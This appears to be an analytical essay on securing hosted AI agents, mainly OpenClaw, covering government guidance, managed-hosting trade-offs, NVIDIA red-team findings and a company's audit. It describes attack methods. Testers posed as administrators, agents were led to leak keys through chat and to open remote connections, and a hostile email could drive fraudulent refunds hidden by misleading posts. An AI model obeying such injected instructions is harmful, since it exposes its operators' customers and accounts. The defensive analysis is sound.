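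CISA (2026) announced the Five Eyes guidance on 1 May. Its main advice is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Organisations should grant little access at first and expand it as they learn how the agent behaves. The agencies also suggest considering simpler automation for repetitive work.

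If the bicycle shop followed this advice literally, its agent would have no access to the customer database, since names and addresses are sensitive. The engineer's version might be acceptable because a person reads each draft and the lookup returns only one customer's orders. Many customers buy an agent to work in their mailbox and business systems, so a strict reading would rule out much of what one-click hosting is for. The agencies may have set such a strict limit because they were also writing for governments and critical infrastructure, where a failure could endanger the public.

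The guidance is less clear about who should carry out the review. It addresses its deployment advice, including threat modeling, to both vendors and operators without saying who should do which tasks. Under one-click hosting, each can reasonably assume that the other has done the review. The provider, which knows the machine and the default role, hasn't seen the customer's data, and the customer hasn't read the role.

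The agencies illustrate the risks with invented scenarios. In one that is close to the shop's situation, a company gives a support agent broad access at startup and adds a scheduling component without reviewing its permissions. An attacker who compromises the component reaches customers' accounts, then the agents that handle billing and refunds. The tests on Google's and Amazon's platforms make the scenario plausible, but it can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen or how much each recommended step would reduce them.

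The agencies acknowledge that standards for agents are immature, and for detailed requirements they mostly refer readers to general frameworks. These include documents on AI risk and zero trust from NIST, the US standards institute. Zero trust means checking every request, even those from inside the network. Later, in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed live monitoring, alerts and ways to halt an agent among possible safeguards, and in September it published guidance on agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.

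Chinese state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Several had to report existing installations to superiors for security checks and possible removal. On 11 March, Parashuraman (2026) wrote in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

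China's restrictions on government use of OpenClaw seem to have varied in scope. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) reports that the ban also covered some employees' personal phones. Particle News' *China curbs OpenClaw on government systems as regulators publish security guidance* says that some institutions allowed OpenClaw with prior approval and that there was no public nationwide ban. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines the same week.

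For agents already in use, the reporting requirement amounts to a review after launch. If employees report honestly, it also gives an institution a list of the agents on its machines, which many of Okta's respondents lacked. Employees who expect to lose a useful tool may not report it.

OpenClaw kept spreading outside the state sector. Operator's *China Restricts OpenClaw* relays a report that local governments had been experimenting with it alongside developers and large technology companies, which shows local interest but isn't evidence of subsidies or other formal support. Baidu held an OpenClaw event in Beijing on 17 March, less than a week after the restrictions became public. In May, Alibaba released MuleRun, a hosted service that the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* describes as the company's answer to the OpenClaw craze. Chinese authorities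 seem to have tried to keep the software away from sensitive offices without discouraging the industry.

### Delay, workarounds and built-in checks

Critics of pre-launch review argue that it delays useful work and drives employees to unapproved tools. An employee who can start an agent in a minute may not wait three weeks for a security meeting. The World Economic Forum, which favors stronger oversight, also warns that too many controls create friction. OpenClaw users have complained about strict approval settings, and at least one went back to an older version to avoid them.

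Unapproved agents are common. A Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 82% of enterprises had agents they hadn't known about. But this doesn't show that slow reviews were the reason. Some employees may never have heard of the review, and others may have worked at companies that had none.

The objection also depends on workarounds canceling out the review's benefits. Suppose 100 employees each want an agent. Without a review, all 100 deploy one unchecked. If a slow review makes 40 of them deploy secretly and the other 60 wait, the company has 40 unchecked agents instead of 100. This is an improvement unless the secret agents are much more dangerous because the security team can't monitor them or shut them down. If 90 employees avoided the review, the critics would have a much better case.

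Supporters of review reply that much of it can take place inside the deployment command. Docker, which sells tools for running agents in containers, calls for policy enforcement that is "integrated, not bolted on". The command could refuse to create a role with wildcard permissions unless the customer gives a reason. It could list every credential the agent holds, with instructions for canceling each one, and install only fixed versions of approved add-ons. Before connecting live accounts, it could send the agent a standard set of hostile messages and check that the agent's actions appear in the log. These checks would add minutes to a deployment instead of weeks.

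Automatic checks work less well when the answer depends on the customer's purpose. A command can detect that a support agent has access to a whole database, but it can't determine whether the agent needs that access. It can require an owner's name, but an employee in a hurry will type a name and continue. The standard attack messages would also become known, and developers might train or adjust their agents to pass them.

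A check that only issues a warning may have little effect. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, only 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocks an action that exceeds an agent's scope. Another 38% said it requires a person's approval, and 24% said it requires only a log entry. If companies treated a failed pre-launch check the same way, many agents with excessive permissions would still go live.

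Companies could reserve human review for the riskiest agents. In the same survey, 53% of respondents said their organisation lets agents act alone on low-risk tasks and has people review riskier ones. The same division would work before launch. An agent that summarizes public news could go live after the automatic checks, while one that reads strangers' messages and can open private records would wait for human review.

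The bicycle shop's agent would have to wait for review, but the shop has no security team to do it. The owner could pay a consultant for an hour, or the provider could offer a review as part of the service. Otherwise he would have only the automatic checks, of which the one that refuses to connect a database login with full access would probably help him most.

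## Stricter defaults and managed hosting

The owner of the bicycle shop can't review an agent's security himself, but he could buy from a company that starts the agent with safer settings. Hosting companies argue that this protects customers better than having them set up their own machines. How much protection he gets depends on the product. With a prebuilt server image, he starts with the provider's settings but has to update OpenClaw himself. A managed host also runs and updates the software for him.

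### The case for managed hosting

An agent on a laptop can usually open whatever its user can, including personal files, logged-in browser sessions and an employer's internal network. DigitalOcean's *7 OpenClaw Security Challenges to Watch for in 2026* argues that a dedicated server keeps the agent away from all of these, so the damage from an attack stays on that server. This helps protect files the agent never needed, but it doesn't protect the accounts that the owner connects to the agent.

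DigitalOcean also presents hosting as a way to deal with unapproved agents. It cites the security company Token Security, which found employees running OpenClaw without permission at 22% of its corporate customers. A company that offers its staff an approved hosted agent probably has a better chance of getting OpenClaw off work laptops than one that only bans it.

Central updates may be the best argument for managed hosting. In the Ollama study by Xu and colleagues, very few of the addresses running outdated versions had moved to a fixed one by the end of the study. A managed host can install a fix for every customer at once, including those who have forgotten they have an agent.

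A host can also configure a difficult setting once and apply it for every customer. The shop's owner is unlikely to know that Docker's forwarded ports can bypass his firewall. Hostinger's *OpenClaw security* says managed hosting can be safer for beginners because it prevents common mistakes with containers, open ports and server permissions. The fair comparison is with the server the same customer would have set up alone, and the scans of early 2026 found tens of thousands of agents with public dashboards, many running old versions.

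### What the sellers concede

Hostinger sells OpenClaw hosting, so its list of what customers must still handle themselves is more convincing than its list of benefits. It compares self-hosted and managed installations in eight areas of security. In six of them, including server hardening and updates, the provider takes over some of the work. But it offers backup tools only "if available", "may" reduce the manual handling of keys and "may" show logs in its control panel. A buyer can't tell from this comparison which protections a particular plan includes.

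In the other two areas, connected apps and high-risk actions, the customer has the same work to do under either arrangement. Hostinger acknowledges that managed hosting doesn't automatically prevent prompt injection. It gives the example of a support agent connected to email, a customer database, a payment processor and Slack. One hostile email could make the agent look up customers' records, issue fraudulent refunds and post misleading messages to hide the refunds.

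DigitalOcean concedes that a malicious skill runs the same way on a cloud server as on a laptop, but it overstates how much hosting helps with exposed agents. It claims that a managed cloud deployment can "solve the problem outright" because the owner's keys are no longer on an exposed local machine. However, a hosted agent needs the same keys on a different machine, and nearly all the exposed OpenClaw addresses that Hunt.io examined were already on cloud or hosting networks. The login and firewall that DigitalOcean includes are better reasons to expect an improvement, but it doesn't report testing how well they work.

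Sophos, a security company, is much stricter and considers OpenClaw safe only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. By that standard, no host could make an agent safe once the customer had connected a real mailbox.

### Risks that hosting adds

A managed host holds many customers' keys, so one flaw can expose all of them, as it did at Smithery. Whether this outweighs the benefits depends on how often customers and hosts fail. Suppose 10,000 customers would each have a 5% chance per year of losing their keys if they ran their own servers. A host reduces the chance that a customer's own mistake causes a loss to 1%, but there is also a 1% chance that attackers break into the host and take everyone's keys. A hosted customer's total chance of a loss is then:

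1 − (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.02, or 2%

Under these assumptions, hosting is the better choice for each customer until the host's own chance of a breach passes about 4%. The average number of victims per year also falls, from 500 to about 200. But in one year out of 100, all 10,000 customers lose their keys and have to replace them at the same time.

The figures are invented, and a customer has little way to estimate the real ones. The chance of a breach may also rise as a host grows, because an attacker has more reason to spend months attacking a company that holds 10,000 customers' keys than a single shop.

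The customer also depends on barriers that only the host can inspect. On a prebuilt server image, the main barrier is the separation between virtual machines, which cloud companies have maintained for years. On some agent hosts, customers may also share a build system or an internal package store, and researchers have found ways to get past the barriers between customers in both.

Managed hosting can also limit what a customer sees. According to Hostinger, a managed service usually gives the customer less administrator control than a rented server does. Without that control, the customer may be unable to install monitoring software or copy the disk after a suspected attack, and must rely on whatever records the host keeps.

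Central updates also carry risks. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that some users upgraded smoothly while others ended up with broken gateways or lost automations. Going back isn't easy because version 2.0 moved conversations into a new database, and TechSpot reports that the project recommends a verified backup before upgrading. A host that installs every release immediately would expose all its customers to such failures, but waiting leaves known flaws open longer. A host could avoid part of this conflict by installing security fixes right away and delaying new features, but only when OpenClaw's developers release them separately.

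### Four failures in NVIDIA's tests

Hosts and customers can both limit what a hijacked agent can do. Some of the best evidence on which measures help comes from professionals who attack agents to find their weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by one such group, the company's AI Red Team. Most of the agents the team encountered took instructions through chat.

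When the testers could exploit an agent, they typically found the same four failures:

- People who should have had no access could give the agent instructions.
- The agent's tools could run any code.
- The agent could connect to any outside address.
- The agent could read keys as plain text.

NVIDIA reports its own tests and describes the sample only as "multiple AI agents", so the findings show which failures recur but not how common they are.

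The most common failure was in access control. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but responded to anyone on the internal network, so one employee could use another's access or copy the credentials. Agents that ignored unauthorized users were much harder to test. OpenClaw's token and pairing provide this kind of protection.

The most common safeguard the testers encountered was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behavior, sometimes with a second model checking the first one's inputs or actions. Neither was reliable. Testers often got an agent to comply by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging it, and one agent wrote and ran a program that gave them a remote connection to its machine.

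A checking model tends to approve routine software development commands, such as running a project's tests or installing a package. But an attacker who controls the test files or the package can make those commands run any code. NVIDIA therefore recommends fixed rules enforced by software outside the model. It also says an agent shouldn't be able to write to files that other programs execute. Otherwise an attacker could have the agent add a command to a shell startup file, and the command would run the next time someone opened a terminal.

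### A separate identity for each agent

Giving an agent its own account limits it to that account's permissions and lets the owner disable it without disabling anything else. Some hosted platforms support this too. On Google's Agent Engine, a customer can supply a service account instead of using the service agent that Google creates. The customer could, for example, grant the account access to one storage bucket, then select it when deploying the agent. A malicious tool could still request a token from the metadata service, as Unit 42's did, but that token should give access only to that bucket. The benefit shrinks if the customer uses the same account for several agents or responds to an early failure by giving it a broad role.

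NVIDIA goes further and recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the person using it. This works well for an assistant that employees consult, since a junior employee can't use it to open the finance director's files. The bicycle shop can't use this approach because its agent responds to strangers who have no accounts in the shop's systems, but the narrow lookup provides the same protection by returning only the sender's own orders.

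### Blocking outbound connections

A firewall can reject every outgoing connection except those on a short list. When NVIDIA's testers faced a well-designed block, they couldn't open a direct connection to the agent's machine and had to do everything through the chat. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable, because they had to keep the agent cooperative, get past filters on its replies and restart sessions when it began to refuse.

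The testers still got some secrets out by leading agents, step by step, to read keys from their own environments and type them into the chat. The network block did not stop this because the chat was an approved channel.

Data can leak through any destination the agent is allowed to reach. The bicycle shop's agent needs access to the mail server, and an email can carry the whole customer table. A list of permitted hosts would therefore not have stopped the theft in the owner's version, but the engineer's mail account would have, because it could only save drafts.

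OpenClaw's proxy can limit outgoing traffic to listed hosts, but it leaves traffic unrestricted unless the owner writes a list. Even then, according to OpenClaw, the limit works only for programs that follow the proxy settings. A malicious program can ignore them and open its own connection. A firewall outside the agent's environment doesn't depend on programs following those settings.

### Keeping keys away from the agent

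NVIDIA's testers found keys in settings files, command histories, code repositories and environment variables. Yet DigitalOcean and Hostinger both recommend environment variables as an alternative to configuration files, and the sample code in E2B's *Deploy OpenClaw* passes the model key to the sandbox that way. An agent with a shell can print every environment variable with one command. As NVIDIA explains, the advice is reasonable when only the owner's own programs run in the environment.

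A proxy that adds the key outside the agent's environment keeps the agent from seeing it. With OpenClaw's version, however, the agent could still see the key if a permitted service repeated it in a reply.

This protection doesn't work well with OpenClaw's sandbox. According to OpenClaw, sandboxed commands receive neither the placeholders nor the proxy settings, so they can't use keys from the shared store. To use one of those keys in a command, an owner has to run the command outside the sandbox or supply the key some other way. Someone in a hurry may well paste the key into the sandbox, which brings back the original problem.

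### Approval for irreversible actions

Under an approval rule, the software must show certain actions to a person and get their approval before carrying them out. Hostinger recommends this for sending external emails, making payments, deleting files and changing live systems.

The list should also include bulk exports of data. Nobody can take back a copy once it has left, though an export may look harmless because it only reads the data. A rule that covered only deletions would have let the bicycle shop's attacker proceed without a prompt.

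How well approval works depends on how carefully the person checks each request. If the shop's agent drafts 60 replies a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, the owner spends 20 minutes a day on them and will probably start to skim. If he has to approve only refunds and exports, he may see two requests a day and read both.

Attackers may also be able to turn off the approval rule. Hostinger warns that someone who takes over OpenClaw's gateway can change the approval settings through the gateway's API. Limits set by the service itself are harder to remove. If the agent's mail account can't send, a person still has to send each message even if an attacker controls the gateway. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours even when the agent has a valid token.

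### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Few organisations have published what they found when they secured their own agents. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine OpenClaw agents running on Google Cloud virtual machines at a healthcare technology company. Maiti is an executive at the healthcare company Commure and runs a security company, so the account is self-reported and its author has a commercial interest in the subject.

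The first server image, dated 3 February 2026, had no firewall. The second, on 16 February, blocked all incoming connections except remote logins for administrators and restricted who could read the settings files containing keys. The third, on 9 March, also logged outgoing connections and filtered the domain names agents could look up.

Two days later, the company used another OpenClaw agent, nicknamed Tony, to search all nine machines for loose credentials and inconsistent settings.

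| What the audit found | Severity | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve keys in one agent's shell startup file | High | Removed |
| An AWS key in another agent's startup file | High | Removed |
| Configuration files that any user of the machine could read, on two machines | High (two findings) | Permissions corrected |
| Settings files with keys or tokens scattered through the workspaces of two agents | Medium (four findings) | Still open |

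The other six machines had no problems above low severity. The company fixed all four high-severity problems the same day, which shows that a scan can quickly find and remove keys left in files. But removing a key from a file doesn't cancel it. The repair saved backups of the startup files, which presumably still contain the keys, and Maiti doesn't mention replacing any of the keys.

The audit also shows that improving the server image has limits. The February image already restricted access to one kind of settings file, yet in March the audit found readable keys elsewhere. Some machines may have predated the new image, or people may have added keys afterward. Even if a host ships a secure image, keys can be exposed once customers start adding credentials.

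Maiti's larger claim concerns a design with four layers. The gVisor sandbox intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system, a proxy holds the keys, a network rule limits each agent to listed destinations, and labels in the prompt mark untrusted text. The paper's summary describes this design as deployed, but later sections call it the "current migration target", and the third server image still lacked the sandbox, the proxy and the network rule. The company had given all nine agents written rules against prompt injection, which Maiti considers part of the weakest layer because that layer relies on the model to obey.

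Maiti argues for the full design by comparing it with eleven case studies by Shapira and colleagues, who spent two weeks attacking OpenClaw agents in a laboratory. Maiti doesn't report repeating those attacks against the new design, but claims that it covers nine of the cases. The paper's table supports eight, because one of the eleven cases was helpful cooperation between agents and needed no defense. The paper also describes 90 days of results, but its dated steps span only 36 days.

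Maiti estimates that the gVisor sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files takes 20% to 40% longer, but an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. If other deployments see similar figures, speed is a weak reason for hosts to leave the sandbox off.

The audit agent, Tony, is itself a risk because it can log in to all nine machines, so an attacker who hijacked it could reach every one. Maiti acknowledges this and suggests scanners that aren't agents. An ordinary script could search files for keys without following instructions hidden in those files.

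### Whether OpenClaw 2.0 brought safer defaults

OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, was an opportunity to make the easiest way to set up an agent safer, since its developers were already rewriting the installer. According to InfoQ, the new installer looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models on the user's computer, and leaves much of the remaining setup to a conversation with the agent. This is convenient, but the agent can be running before its owner has thought about its permissions.

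In its announcement, OpenClaw gives simpler installation and a better browser app as the original goals, and mentions security only in a list of areas that the release touched. The security improvements that TechSpot lists are masked prompts that keep credentials out of the chat, an optional connection to the password manager 1Password, information about a plugin's origin before installation, and a way to restrict file access to the agent's workspace. One-time approvals also expire when an automation's behavior changes, so an attacker can't rely on an approval that the owner gave for a harmless version of a task.

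The technology news site The Register criticized OpenClaw for leaving the sandbox off by default, storing secrets unencrypted, and offering shared sessions without file or network boundaries. It concluded that the release made OpenClaw accessible to more people without making it secure by default.

OpenClaw's documentation confirms the first two criticisms. In early September, its *Configuration* still listed the sandbox as off by default. That month, OpenClaw also described the secret store as an unencrypted database protected by file permissions, and recommended 1Password or the secrets manager Vault to owners who need stronger protection.

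Neither weakness was new, so on these two points version 2.0 left owners about as exposed as before.

The sandbox matters more than the encryption because it limits what the agent can open. Encryption would protect keys on a stolen disk or backup but do less against a hijacked agent.

Shared sessions may add a risk that OpenClaw's earlier, mostly personal agents didn't have. According to TechSpot, an administrator can give another person read-only access, let them suggest or draft messages, or allow full participation. These levels control what people can do in the conversation. If The Register is right that they come with no file or network boundary, a full participant may be able to use whatever the agent can reach, including other people's accounts. NVIDIA's testers exploited a very similar arrangement.

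The next release, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1*, added two protections for people who follow the standard steps. Its quick setup for machines without a screen, such as rented servers, gives the owner a one-time login link and instructions for an encrypted tunnel instead of exposing a reusable gateway credential. The release also stops an update if the owner hasn't settled a plugin's permissions or if existing approval settings haven't transferred properly.

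Some alternatives to OpenClaw isolate agents by design. VentureBeat suggested one of them, NanoClaw, which runs agents in containers, to organisations that want a narrower security boundary than OpenClaw 2.0 offers. A managed host can also turn on OpenClaw's sandbox for its own customers without waiting for OpenClaw to change its default.

### Warnings and changed defaults

When researchers or customers expose a dangerous default, a provider can warn people about it or change it. Providers have done both.

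| Provider | Problem | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Broad default identity on Agent Engine | Revised documentation, advice to supply a separate account, and a changed deployment process | Mostly a warning |
| AWS | Wildcard permissions in the toolkit's role | A notice that the role isn't for production | Warning |
| E2B | Insecure settings in sample code | Advice to turn them off after testing | Warning |
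| OpenClaw | Gateways without a login | A login required by default | Changed default |
| OpenClaw | Commands that run outside a sandbox | Documentation of an optional sandbox | Warning |
| Railway | Immediate deletion through the API | A 48-hour delay | Changed default |
| Replit | One database for testing and live data | Separate databases | Changed default |

The configuration files that Zhang and colleagues collected from users' backups suggest that changing a default does more than recommending a setting. Most of the files had the gateway login that OpenClaw's setup creates, but the survey found none with the sandbox, which OpenClaw only recommends.

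Railway and Replit changed their services after customers publicized their losses, whereas Google and AWS mostly revised their documentation after researchers reported problems to them. Publicity may explain the difference, but Google and AWS also faced a harder repair, because the permissions an agent needs depend on its work, while the same deletion delay suits nearly every customer.

A strict default can also fail if it stops the agent from working, as DigitalOcean's customers found with its sandbox. A sandbox that allowed common tasks and required user approval for the rest might protect more people, because fewer of them would look for a way around it.

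A new default in downloadable software or a server image usually protects only new installations. A managed host can also change existing customers' settings, which neither a warning nor a better image can do. But changing those settings can break agents that depend on the old permissions. To reduce the damage, a host could record for a month which permissions each agent uses, then offer the customer a role limited to those. The record would miss a task that runs once a year, and if an attacker had already hijacked the agent, it would count the attacker's actions as normal use. The customer would still have to read the proposed role before accepting it.
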